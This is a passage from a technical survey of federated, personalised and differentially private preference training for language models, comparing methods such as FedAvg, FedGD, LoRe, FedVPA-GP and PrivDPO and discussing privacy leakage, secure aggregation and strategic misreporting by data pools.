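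The pooled model's large margins also suggest that it was a weak baseline. If users' labels conflict evenly, margins near zero minimise the loss, at 0.69. The pooled model was extremely confident and wrong half the time, which implies an average loss of at least 7.8 on held-out pairs. It had probably memorised individual labels. Each style had 26,000 prompts and each of the 40 users received 650 of them, so apparently only one user judged each pair, and training made about ten passes over the data.

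Stopping earlier might have produced a much better starting point. A developer with pooled data could also give the model information about whose judgement it is predicting, which this comparison didn't allow. The gap between 93% and 52% is therefore good evidence that FedAvg works here, but it does little to show that central training can't.

### When one taste is in the majority

Kim and colleagues then changed the group sizes to 15, 15, 5 and 5. Thirty users now preferred elementary answers and ten preferred PhD-level ones, while opinion on humour was still split 20–20. A shared model that always predicts the majority's preference would be right on 75% of the pairs about level and 50% of the pairs about humour, or 62.5% overall. After 200 rounds, FedAvg scored 61.80%, so it had almost completely learned the majority's preference.

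Ten steps of fine-tuning left accuracy at 61.75%. The average margin on wrongly ranked pairs was −27.02. Nearly 97% of those pairs had positive headroom, so fine-tuning pushed them in the right direction, but ten steps corrected only 2% of them.

Changing how the server chose users for each round fixed the problem. It took one user from each of the four groups and a fifth user at random, instead of sampling all five at random. Accuracy after ten local steps rose to 92.35%.

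Ordinary FedAvg also recovered when training lasted 400 rounds, reaching 90.55% after ten local steps. Kim and colleagues conclude that imbalance slows training but doesn't prevent it from working. Oddly, the shared model leaned less toward the majority's preferences after longer training, and its accuracy before fine-tuning fell from 61.80% to 55.60%. Only five users train in each round, so the final model depends partly on who took part in the last few rounds. Repeated runs would show whether the improvement came from the extra rounds or from a lucky sample of users.

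An earlier version of the study, in Kim's dissertation, found that a single model was still the best starting point with groups of 5, 15, 15 and 5. Although these groups look just as unequal, opinion split 20–20 on both level and humour, so there was no majority for the shared model to fit. Unequal group sizes seem to matter only when they create a majority on some question.

### How FedGD finds the groups

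A real server doesn't know which users share a taste. FedGD, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, spends the first half of training finding out. The server keeps several temporary models, called experts, and a reference model whose only job is to give the experts a common starting point. (It is unrelated to the reference model in DPO.)

1. The server assigns each user to an expert at random.
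2. In each round it samples users so that every current group has an equal chance of taking part, whatever its size. Each sampled user trains their group's expert.
3. The server moves each expert 60% of the way towards the average of the models its users have returned since the last regrouping. It sets the reference model to the plain average of all the models returned in that round.
4. Every 20 rounds, each user tests all the experts on held-back pairs and joins the one with the lowest loss. The server then resets every expert to the reference model, so that none retains what it learned from former members.

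In the second half, the server fixes the groups, discards the experts and the reference model, and trains a new reward model from scratch. It continues to sample the groups evenly. When it averages the returned models, it weights each user within a group by how much data they have, and it weights the groups equally.

Starting the second phase from scratch loses little, because the reference model learns from groupings that are unreliable for the first 100 to 140 rounds. When the second phase continued from the reference model, accuracy after ten local steps was 87.95% rather than 94.55% with equal groups, and 91.00% rather than 92.35% with unequal ones.

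With four experts, FedGD recovered the four simulated groups exactly, but it didn't need to recover them all to perform well. With two experts, it separated the users by preferred level, the only question with a majority, and reached 91.00%.

| Method, 400 rounds, unequal groups | Before fine-tuning | After 10 steps | After 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user's own data only | 50.25% | 51.30% | 58.70% |
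| Pooled data | 56.00% | 56.90% | 62.60% |
| FedBiscuit | 78.45% | 77.85% | 80.80% |
| True groups, pooled within each | 92.30% | 91.70% | 91.60% |
| FedAvg | 55.60% | 90.55% | 93.80% |
| FedGD | 54.95% | 92.35% | 93.75% |

Over the same 400 rounds, FedGD led plain FedAvg by 1.8 points after ten local steps, but the lead was gone after 80. Faster adjustment could be valuable on a phone, but a hospital can easily run 80 steps. FedBiscuit's result is weak evidence about grouping in general, because its averaging formula makes the selectors slow to train.

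### Thirty-four real annotators

The gains were much smaller with real people. Kim and colleagues used 34 annotators' judgements of Reddit summaries and fine-tuned for 240 steps. The table shows the accuracy, after fine-tuning, of reward models built on three language models.

| Method | Qwen2-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each annotator's own data only | 54.59% | 61.12% | 67.71% |
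| Pooled data | 61.00% | 64.53% | 66.41% |
| FedBiscuit | 57.06% | Not reported | Not reported |
| FedAvg | 63.00% | 68.53% | 71.47% |
| FedGD | 64.41% | 70.29% | 72.35% |

FedGD's lead of 1.41 points on the smallest model amounts to 24 of the 1,700 test pairs (50 per annotator) and comes from a single training run. But FedGD came first with all three models, which makes a small real advantage more plausible. Replacing the smallest model with Gemma raised FedAvg's accuracy by more than eight points, far more than any choice of grouping did.

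Fine-tuning also helped less than in the simulation. It added 2.2 points to FedAvg's accuracy with the smallest model and only 0.2 points with Gemma. These annotators had agreed standards, so they probably had few conflicting preferences for a personal model to learn. FedBiscuit's models lost about two points during fine-tuning.

FedAvg beat pooled training by two to five points. Part of that lead may come from weighting, because the test weights all annotators equally and pooled training doesn't. If the server gave each annotator's model equal weight, as in Kim's dissertation, FedAvg's training objective was closer to what the test measures.

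These results measure how well a reward model predicts choices. They don't show whether people would prefer the answers of a language model that used it. Training a separate language model for every annotator would be expensive, but a shared one could write several answers, and the site's reward model could pick one.

### Fixing the shared part in advance

Fine-tuning at a site can change every trained weight. Other methods fix in advance which part of the reward model everyone shares and which part is personal.

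Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, split the LoRA adapter. User i's weight matrix is

Θᵢ = Θ₀ + BWᵢ,

where Θ₀ is the starting matrix, B is common to all users and Wᵢ belongs to user i. B determines the directions in which any user's model can move away from the starting point, and Wᵢ determines how far this user's model moves along each of them. The method fits all these matrices together on everyone's preference pairs.

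Their theory estimates how many pairs each user needs for a given accuracy. For a d₁ by d₂ matrix, rank k and N users, the number is proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to d₁d₂ when the whole matrix is trainable and to k(d₁/N + d₂) when users share B. With a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 16 and 40 users, these expressions come to 16.8 million and 67,000. Most of the reduction comes from LoRA itself, since separate adapters would give 131,000. Sharing B only roughly halves that figure because each user still needs a large personal matrix.

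If users' tastes don't fit into k common directions, though, the bound contains an extra error that more preference pairs can't remove. In tests on Reddit summaries, the method predicted choices with 74.65% accuracy using Llama-3 8B, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. With GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%.

*Low-rank reward modelling* makes the personal part much smaller. *LoRe* (2025) trains a few basis reward functions, v₁ to v_K, for everyone, and gives each user n a list of K weights. The user's reward for an answer y is

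rₙ(y) = wₙ₁v₁(y) + … + wₙ_Kv_K(y).

Suppose one basis function rewards brevity and another rewards technical depth. A short answer scores 2 for brevity and 0 for depth, and a detailed one scores 0 and 3. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 prefers the short answer, by 1.6 to 0.6. A user with the weights reversed prefers the detailed one, by 2.4 to 0.4. Real basis functions rarely have such clear meanings, because training produces whatever functions best fit the labels.

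Once the basis functions are fixed, adding a user means estimating only K numbers. Freedman cites a study of a similar method in which ten comparisons were enough. *LoRe* reports that its method predicts better than competing methods for both existing and new users, and remains effective as the number of users grows. But the model can represent a new user's tastes only as a combination of the original users' tastes. If none of the original users cared whether medical advice cites its sources, the basis functions may not measure it, and changing the weights won't fix that.

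The choice of allowed weights also matters when users have opposite tastes. *LoRe* requires weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so users who like jokes and users who dislike them need separate basis functions. Freedman allowed negative weights, which lets one function serve both groups. The shared function measures how humorous an answer is, and the sign of each user's weight reflects whether they like humor, the same division as in Kim and colleagues' account of averaging.

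Both methods used training data stored in one place, but they would suit data kept at separate sites. The server could average B or the basis functions while each site kept its own Wᵢ or weights.

### Inferring a site's type of preference

Koo and colleagues designed FedVPA-GP for separate sites from the start. It summarises each site's preferences in a list of 32 numbers, z. An encoder estimates z from the differences between the answers people at the site chose and those they rejected. A shared selector then uses z when it predicts a choice. The server trains one language model that also receives z, so it can answer differently for different sites.

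When each site has little data, the encoder tends to produce nearly the same z for everyone, a failure known as *posterior collapse*. To counter this, FedVPA-GP pulls each site's estimate towards a weighted mixture of other sites' estimates, and the site learns which of the others to give more weight. The server also sorts the sites into two equal clusters and pulls each cluster's z towards one of two perpendicular directions.

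The table shows win rates against the untrained Qwen-2 model in the earlier test, where half the sites labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The simple version in the second row has z but neither remedy for collapse.

| Method | Helpfulness, 10 sites | Harmlessness, 10 sites | Helpfulness, 100 sites | Harmlessness, 100 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated DPO | 48.1% | 77.3% | 41.5% | 67.2% |
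| Simple version | 62.2% | 84.6% | 53.1% | 77.3% |
| FedVPA-GP | 66.5% | 89.2% | 55.2% | 82.3% |

FedVPA-GP also did well at sites that had not taken part in training, where it only had to estimate z. Its win rates were 63.2% for helpfulness and 91.2% for harmlessness, two to three points below those at the training sites. The simple version's win rates fell by seven to nine points. When the share of helpfulness sites varied between 20% and 80%, FedVPA-GP's helpfulness win rate stayed between 65% and 68%.

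These gains are hard to explain with the published formula. It adds an adjustment f(z) to the selector's scores for "A" and "B", and f depends only on z, not on the answers. For a given site, the adjustment therefore shifts every prediction towards the same position, A or B, regardless of which answer is there. Such a shift can't turn a selector that favours cautious answers into one that favours helpful ones. The software may work differently from the formula.

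Koo and colleagues report that the simple version's z values for the two kinds of site stayed mixed together, yet this version accounts for 14 of the 18 points that FedVPA-GP gained in helpfulness with ten sites. If z barely distinguished the sites, something other than personalisation probably produced much of the improvement. Each evaluation also used at most 30 samples, which gives a single win rate a standard error of about nine points, but the paper states uncertainties of one to three.

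### Errors that a personal model confirms

Kim and colleagues' accuracy figures measure agreement with a user's own held-out labels, so they can't reveal mistakes the user makes consistently. If a clinic's staff consistently prefer answers that recommend an outdated dose, fine-tuning trains the clinic's reward model to score those answers higher. Its measured accuracy rises because the test labels contain the same mistake. In a single shared model, labels from other hospitals would have counteracted this mistake.

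The shared model can still serve as a check. A reviewer could look at the pairs where a site's adjusted model differs most from the shared one, or test every site's model on questions with verified answers. This would catch the outdated dose. It wouldn't help with bluntness, which has no verified answer, but the developer wanted to keep the clinic's own preference there.

Safety limits are harder to combine with personal models. Koo and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation could create filter bubbles that reinforce harmful biases, and they call for robust safety guardrails. They suggest that FedVPA-GP reduces the risk because it models harmlessness explicitly. But harmlessness is only one of the two preference types it models, and a site that rewards only helpfulness is supposed to get the other type, helpfulness. The paper reports one harmlessness figure per method, with no breakdown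 by kind of site, so it doesn't show how the language model responds to a dangerous request from a helpfulness site.

Adding a common safety score to each site's reward wouldn't set a firm limit either. If an answer loses 5 points for breaking a rule but gains 8 from the site's reward model by doing so, training will favour breaking the rule. A firmer design rejects any answer that fails a common safety test before the site's reward model scores it. The developer can enforce this if it runs the language model on its own servers. A site that holds the weights could remove the test or fine-tune the model to get around it, and the developer would then have to rely on contracts and audits.

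## What a site's updates reveal, and how to hide it

Preference pairs can leak even if they never leave a site, because the site calculates everything it sends from them. An update can disclose which answer someone chose, and the finished model can disclose whose judgements it learned from. Cryptography can hide each site's update from the server, and random noise can limit what anyone learns from the sum of the updates. The noise makes training less accurate, especially for small pools.

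### What updates and finished models give away

A DPO update computed from one pair reveals the label to anyone who knows the two answers. The update moves the policy along the gradient of answer 1's log-probability minus answer 2's, a direction that depends on the model and the text but not on the label. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that swapping the label changes only the number that multiplies this direction. That number is positive if the annotator chose answer 1 and negative if they chose answer 2.

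Averaging over a small batch doesn't prevent this. A gradient from 20 pairs is a weighted sum of 20 directions in a space with millions of dimensions, so a server that knows the text of all 20 pairs can usually solve for the weights and recover every label. If the site takes several local steps, the calculation becomes approximate, because the model changes between steps. Keeping the prompts and answers private is a better defence, because the server then doesn't know the directions. But in designs where the server writes the answers and the sites return votes or scores, the server already has the text and receives the preferences directly.

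Finished models leak too. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, tested a membership inference attack, in which an attacker who has a preference pair tries to find out whether the model trained on it. Their attack scores the pair by

π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻),

which tends to be higher for pairs the model has seen. They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen training pair scores higher than a pair the model never saw, so 0.5 is guessing. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

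| Model and data | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Stack Exchange answers | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2, Stack Exchange answers | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B, film reviews | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2, film reviews | 0.77 | 0.55 |

Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, since only DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs. But the PPO results don't show that a federated reward model is safe, because the reward model does train on the pairs and the sites exchange it every round.

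The attack requires the starting model's probabilities, which an outsider may not have. Substituting a smaller model from the same family worked nearly as well, lowering the score for a 7-billion-parameter model on Stack Exchange from 0.91 to 0.88. Sites and servers in federated training already have the starting model and every later version. Under simplifying assumptions, Feng and colleagues also derive that smaller training sets are more exposed, which implies a greater risk for small pools.

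An attacker may also recover text. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) cites earlier evidence that memorised text can surface and persist through RLHF and direct preference training.

### Adding updates without seeing them

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the sites' updates without revealing any single update to it. Each pair of sites shares a secret random number, called a mask. One site adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the masked updates.

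In the earlier FedAvg example, three sites changed a number by 0.10, 0.20 and −0.40, and held 60%, 30% and 10% of the pairs. Each site multiplies its change by its share of the pairs, then masks the result.

| Site | Weighted change | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | +0.53 with B, +0.31 with C | 0.90 |
| B | 0.06 | −0.53 with A, +0.27 with C | −0.20 |
| C | −0.04 | −0.31 with A, −0.27 with B | −0.62 |
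| Total | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |

The server gets the correct total, 0.08, but the masked messages don't reveal that site C's update went in the opposite direction. Real protocols use whole numbers that wrap round at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, so a masked message is equally likely to be any number in that range. They also let the remaining sites help remove the masks of a site that drops out.

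Secure aggregation still leaves the total visible. If sites A and B share their updates with the server, the server can subtract them from the total and recover site C's. If only one hospital holds medical pairs, most of the information in the total about medical answers comes from that hospital. Secure aggregation also doesn't stop an attack on the finished model, because the model is the same as it would have been without masks.

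Jiang, Liu and Sarkar write that combining secure aggregation with preference training would require new protocols. New protocols seem unnecessary for FedAvg, because the server only adds up numbers, whichever loss produced them. Secure aggregation does conflict with designs that need individual values, such as APPA, whose server tracks each group's scores. Masks also prevent the server from inspecting a suspicious update.

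### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a result, even if they already know everything else in the dataset. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and M a randomised procedure, such as training with added noise. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set O of possible results,

P(M(D) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in O) + δ.

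If δ is zero, seeing the result can multiply an observer's odds about the record by at most e^ε. An observer who initially considers a label's two possible answers equally likely can become at most 73% sure of the label when ε is 1, 98% when ε is 4, and 99.97% when ε is 8. The formal guarantee at ε = 8 is therefore very weak, although real attacks usually fall well short of the limit.

The second number, δ, allows for a small chance of failure. It should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. Otherwise, a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen record in full could meet the definition.

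Each further use of the same data adds to the total privacy loss. Two releases at ε = 1 have a combined ε of at most 2, and more careful accounting gives a bound that grows more slowly over many releases. Calculations that use only a private result, without returning to the data, add nothing.

A value of ε means little without the unit of protection, which is whatever may differ between D and D′.

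| Unit | What the guarantee hides | What it can leave exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Which answer someone chose in one pair | The prompt, the answers and the fact that the person took part |
| Pair | The prompt, both answers and the label | Patterns across one person's many pairs |
| Person | Everything one person contributed | What the members of a pool have in common |

Protecting labels is enough when the text is public, as with Reddit posts and machine-written summaries, but not when a prompt could identify the user even without a name. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks about changing medication for early-onset Parkinson's disease.

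Protecting each pair separately may still do little for a busy annotator. If ε is 1 for each pair, the basic guarantee for someone with 20 pairs has an ε of 20. The busiest annotator in the Reddit summary data made 12,985 judgements. Even protecting each person doesn't protect a company's trade secrets if all its experts' choices reflect them. Protecting those secrets would require treating the whole site as one record, and with only a dozen sites the necessary noise would probably drown out the feedback.

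### Flipping some labels on purpose

Randomised response protects a label before it leaves the annotator or the site. The true label is kept with probability

q = e^ε/(e^ε + 1)

and flipped otherwise. At ε = 1, q is 0.731. Suppose 70% of a pool prefers answer 1. The share reported for answer 1 is then

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.269 = 59.2%.

The server can use q to undo the shift on average: (0.592 − 0.269)/(0.731 − 0.269) = 70%. But the correction magnifies random error, so matching the standard error without flipping takes about 5.4 times as many labels. With 100 judgements, the standard error rises from 4.6 to 10.6 percentage points, so a small clinic could appear to hold the opposite opinion. With 10,000 judgements, it is 1.1 points.

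Random flips cause the largest proportional loss of precision when annotators nearly all agree. If 99% prefer answer 1, the server needs 94 times as many labels to match the precision it would have without flips, because the flips add far more randomness than the annotators' own disagreement does.

The correction also matters when pools choose different levels of privacy. If a hospital uses ε = 0.5, an 80% preference appears as 57% in the reported labels. A server that trains on those labels without correcting them would treat the hospital as almost indifferent and give its preference less influence than that of a pool that flipped no labels.

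Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, analyse randomised response for reward models. In their bound, flipping has the same effect as shrinking the dataset from n pairs to

n × ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))².

For an evenly split pool, this is a factor of 4.7 at ε = 1. They also prove that for small ε, no method that hides each label before sharing it can improve on the resulting dependence on ε and n by more than logarithmic factors.

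They tested the method on 38,821 helpfulness pairs, using a language model with about a billion parameters. The third column shows their formula applied to that dataset.

| Method | Win rate | Equivalent number of unflipped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 53.8% | None |
| Private, ε = 0.1 | 53.0% | 97 |
| Private, ε = 0.5 | 55.4% | 2,300 |
| Private, ε = 2 | 60.7% | 22,500 |
| DPO without privacy | 70.4% | 38,821 |

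The failure at ε = 0.1 is unsurprising given the formula. But the formula doesn't explain the whole gap between the last two rows, because the private runs also used a different training method. Running that method without flipping would have shown how much of the gap came from privacy.

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues object that flipped labels bias DPO, and propose a method called PrivDPO. Let ψ be the usual weight on a pair's gradient, which is 0.5 at the start of training. PrivDPO replaces it with

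- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability q;
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), otherwise.

At ε = 1 and ψ = 0.5, the weight is 1.08 with probability 73% and −1.08 with probability 27%. The average is still 0.5, but more than a quarter of the pairs move the model in the wrong direction, and every weight is about twice its normal size.

This is the same as flipping the label and then correcting the DPO loss for the known flip rate. The correction multiplies the loss for the reported label by q, subtracts 1 − q times the loss for the opposite label, and divides by 2q − 1. The objection therefore applies only to uncorrected flipping. PrivDPO is easy to add to large training runs, and Jiang, Xiao and colleagues used it on models with up to 32 billion parameters. But it draws fresh randomness each time it uses a pair, so a second pass over the data doubles the basic ε. A site that flips each label once and stores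 the result can train on it for any number of rounds without increasing ε.

### Clipping and noise

When the text is private as well, the usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, a site computes a separate gradient for each pair in the batch, shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, averages all the gradients, and adds random noise scaled in proportion to C.

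Shortening gradients, or *clipping*, can weaken minority opinion even before any noise is added. Suppose 80% of judgements favour answer 1 and 20% favour answer 2, and scale the gradients so that each one's length equals the probability the model gives to the answer the annotator rejected. If the model correctly predicts 80%, gradients have length 0.2 for the majority's labels and 0.8 for the minority's, and the two groups' gradients cancel out. A clipping limit of C = 0.4 halves the minority's gradients and leaves the majority's unchanged, so training settles at a prediction of 90%, where 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2 × 0.4. With C = 0.1, it settles at 97.5%. Clipping whole updates from sites can have a similar effect, because a pool that disagrees with the shared model tends to send a longer update.

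A higher limit avoids this distortion but requires more noise, and the noise needed to hide one pair is the same for a small pool as for a large one. If a clinic with 500 pairs and a contractor with 499,500 each add their own noise, the noise in the clinic's average gradient is 999 times as large. If twelve sites each add enough noise to protect their own data, the sum contains about 3.5 times as much noise as it would if one trusted server added it. Secure aggregation can reduce this total because the server sees only the sum, so each site can add a twelfth of the required variance, provided the sites do so honestly.

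Noise also grows with the number of trained weights, because every weight gets its own. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar tried this in their small experiment, with 4,096 trained weights and noise of standard deviation

C√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε.

With C = 1, δ = 0.00001 and ε = 1, this is 4.8 per weight. The noise vector is then about 310 times as long as the longest gradient that clipping allows. That probably explains why the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly varied erratically as ε changed.

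The formula also covers only one release, but training lasted 50 rounds, and Jiang, Liu and Sarkar don't describe how they account for privacy loss across rounds. Even if each site released just one gradient per round, and one pair could change it by no more than C, a nominal ε of 1 per round would total about 8 under a standard accounting method, or 50 under simple addition.

They conjecture that DPO is unusually sensitive to noise because its gradient is the difference between two other gradients. But their formula for the number of pairs needed can't be right as stated, because it divides by the square of the smallest |h| in the data, and h is 0 for every pair when training starts.

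### Adding noise only to the reward model

Cho and Sun avoid adding noise to the policy. They freeze a language model, use it to turn each answer into a vector of d features, and train only a linear score on those features. If every feature vector has norm at most L, each pair's gradient has norm at most 2L, so clipping at C = 2L never distorts the result. DPO's gradients have no such limit, because ∇log π can be very large for an unlikely answer.

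Once the reward model is private, using it causes no further privacy loss. The server can train a policy on its scores, or have the original language model write N answers and return the one with the highest score. In one example, a user asked for a chief executive's phone number. The system gave an invented number when N was two or four, but refused when N was eight or more.

In their main theorem, the policy's shortfall from the best possible value of the RLHF objective is at most proportional to

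(d/β) × (1/n + 1/(n²ε²)),

leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term is the ordinary error from having only n pairs, and the second is the cost of privacy. Halving a pool quadruples the second term but only doubles the first.

If we ignore the hidden constants, privacy adds little to the bound, since the second term is larger than the first only when n is below 1/ε², which is four pairs at ε = 0.5. But the constants grow with d, because they depend on how much the features vary in their least variable direction, and features of limited length can't vary much in thousands of directions at once. The theorem's minimum sample size also grows with d. Gemma-2B, the model in the experiments, has 2,048 features, for which the theorem needs at least 170,000 pairs to hold with 95% confidence, but the experiment trained on 32,000.

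Cho and Sun also prove a lower limit on the error of any private method. This limit confirms that the privacy term is unavoidable when n is between d/ε and 1/ε², but that range exists only if ε is below 1/d, or about 0.0005 for Gemma-2B.

The table shows how often each method ranked held-out HH-RLHF pairs correctly.

| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
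| Private reward model and private policy training | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| Private reward model only | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |

The comparison gives the reward model an advantage. Cho and Sun scored it on the rewards it gives, which it was trained to get right. They scored the other two methods on the total log-probability of each answer, which tends to be higher for short answers whatever the policy has learned. They also report no result without differential privacy. Accuracy barely changes with ε, so the frozen features may limit accuracy more than the noise does.

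A simulation with a known true reward gives a fairer comparison. With 1,000 pairs, ε = 1 and a strong penalty for leaving the reference model, the shortfall was 0.024 for Cho and Sun's method and 0.270 for private DPO. With a weak penalty and only 100 pairs, private DPO had the smaller shortfall, 0.176 against 0.323. Private DPO might therefore be better for a small pool when the policy is meant to change a lot.

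A reward model trained without privacy protection leaks a little information about its training data each time someone uses it. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) makes this point about choosing the best of several answers, and adds noise to the scores before each choice. The same concern applies when sites share scores, since a site may return thousands of them during training. Training the site's reward model privately at the start would protect all of these scores.

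### Replacing private pairs with synthetic ones

*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) uses private reward models to label new data. Its method, DPPrefSyn, represents each private pair by the difference between its two answers, sorts the pairs into five clusters, and trains a private linear reward model for each cluster. A language model then writes five answers to each of many public prompts. For each prompt, the method picks a cluster with probability proportional to its size, then pairs the answer that the cluster's reward model scores highest with the one it scores lowest. Developers can reuse the synthetic pairs for any number of models without further privacy loss.

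On HH-RLHF at ε = 2, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on synthetic pairs won 56.5% of comparisons with the answers people had preferred. Private training on the real pairs reached 37.0%, and training on them without privacy reached 38.7%. Training on synthetic data can work better than training on the real data it came from because a capable chat model wrote the synthetic answers. In a test with newer models, private training on real pairs gave Llama-3-8B a win rate of 45.8%. Training on synthetic pairs instead gave 60.3% when Qwen-3-4B wrote the answers, but only 42.3% when Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote them. Gao and Yang report that their method still performs best when all methods use the same prompts or the same answer generator.

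They also ran Feng and colleagues' attack. It scored 0.62 to 0.70 against models trained privately on real pairs at ε = 4, well below the 0.98 that this ε allows. It scored about 0.51, no better than guessing, against models trained on synthetic pairs. But the score was just as low when they generated the synthetic pairs without noise, so the protection in this test came from keeping the real pairs out of the final training. The test can't show what the noise added.

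Two of Gao and Yang's choices matter for small pools. They discard clusters with too few pairs, because each pair in a small cluster has more influence and would need more noise to hide it. This could leave a clinic with unusual preferences out of the synthetic data. They also set δ to one divided by the number of private pairs, which gives weaker privacy than is usually advised.

### Gboard, Apple and POPri

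The largest deployments protect people's typing and writing, not their judgements of chatbot answers. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes the next-word predictors in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. By February 2024, Google had launched more than 30 of these models in over 15 countries, all using federated training and differential privacy for each person. Their ε values ranged from 0.994 to 13.69, with δ at 10⁻¹⁰.

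The strongest guarantees needed very large populations. For Brazilian Portuguese, more than 12,000 phones took part in each of 2,000 rounds, and no phone took part more than twice. The smaller population in Spain got a weaker guarantee, with an ε of 3.42. A dozen hospitals can't copy this approach if each hospital counts as one participant.

In Gboard, the server adds the noise after receiving the updates, so the privacy guarantee limits what someone examining the model can learn about a user, but not what the server can learn. Google used secure aggregation to hide individual updates for just two of the models, Spanish in Spain and English in the United States.

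Apple describes a different approach in *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*. Apple writes a large set of synthetic emails and sends numerical summaries of them to phones whose owners have opted in to sharing analytics. Each phone compares these summaries with a few recent emails and reports which synthetic email is closest, adding random noise to the report. Apple learns which synthetic emails are selected most often across all the phones and uses them to improve features such as email summaries. The page gives no value for ε.

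Apple uses a similar poll to find popular requests for Genmoji, its custom emoji. Hundreds of people must use the same term before Apple can detect it. This protects someone with a unique request, but the same kind of poll about preferences would also miss an opinion that only 50 people hold.

Neither company uses these systems to collect preferences for aligning a chatbot. POPri, described in *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), comes closer in method. A language model on the server writes sample texts. Each phone scores how close the samples are to its owner's own text and returns the scores with noise. The server ranks the samples by score, turns the ranking into preference pairs, and uses DPO to teach the language model to write more realistic samples. The server then trains a small model for the phones on the synthetic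 text.

POPri closed up to 68% of the gap in next-word accuracy between fully private training and training without privacy. Earlier synthetic-data methods closed up to 52%, and federated training with differential privacy closed 10%. In POPri, a text is "preferred" because it resembles what people write, even if they would not consider it a good answer. A developer could instead have the phones report their owners' opinions of chatbot answers, which would make POPri a private version of score-sharing. Hou and colleagues' results don't show how well that would work, especially when the owners disagree.

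### Data protection law

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a hospital that trains a model on its clinicians' identifiable judgements needs a legal basis even if the data never leave the building. The regulation covers any information about an identifiable person, and it counts any use of that information as processing.

The trained model may be covered as well. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting people's data from it, by direct attack or through ordinary queries, is insignificant. Regulators decide case by case, and the board lists resistance to membership inference among the factors they may consider, so Feng and colleagues' results would be relevant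 to a hospital that wants to share a DPO-trained model. Differential privacy can support a claim of anonymity, but the regulation doesn't specify a value of ε that would be sufficient.

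## Pools that misreport or attack

A pool may exaggerate its real opinion to move the shared model toward it, label carelessly because it gets paid either way, or try to plant harmful behaviour. Suitable rules and payments can discourage exaggeration and carelessness, but they won't deter a pool that wants to do damage. To stop an attacker, the server has to filter what pools send, and the usual filters can't distinguish an attacker from an honest pool with minority views.

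### Why exaggeration pays

Suppose three clinics want medical answers of about 100, 200 and 600 words, and the server averages the lengths they report. Honest reports give an average of 300 words, but the third clinic can raise it to the 600 it wants by reporting 1,500. If the server uses the median instead, honest reports give 200 words, and the third clinic can't gain by misreporting, because any report above 200 leaves the median unchanged and a lower one can only lower it. The drawback is that the median stays at 200 whether the third clinic wants 250 words or 2,000.

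Labels limit how much a pool can exaggerate, because it can't prefer an answer in more than 100% of its judgements, but a pool can often still exaggerate enough to change which answer is preferred overall. If one pool prefers answer 1 in 60% of its judgements and two other pools of equal size prefer it in 30%, a model trained on the pooled labels predicts 40%. The first pool can raise this to 53% by labelling every pair in favour of answer 1. It can do this without lying by taking an internal majority vote before training.

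With more than two answers, a pool can also gain by misranking an answer it doesn't care about. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) traces this incentive to the Borda count, which ordinary reward models follow. In the earlier example, 55% of people ranked three answers A, B, C and 45% ranked them B, C, A.

| Reported rankings | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|
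| Both pools honest | 1.10 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| First pool reports A, C, B | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Second pool also reports C, B, A | 1.10 | 0.45 | 1.45 |

The first pool gets its favourite, A, by moving B to last place. The second pool prefers C to A, so it can respond by putting C first. Answer C then wins, although everyone prefers B to C.

### Charging pools for their influence

Park and colleagues show how far one labeller can move the result under the minimum rule, which takes the lowest support anyone reports for each answer and rescales these figures to add up to 100%. In their example with two answers, one labeller gives answer 1 60% and everyone else gives it 20%. The lowest figures are 20% for answer 1 and 40% for answer 2, so answer 1 gets 33% after rescaling. If the labeller reports about 87% instead, answer 1 gets 60%, however many other labellers there are.

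Their remedy is a charge based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. Each labeller i reports a set of probabilities Pᵢ, one for each answer. The server picks the result P* with the smallest total distance d from all the reports, then charges labeller i

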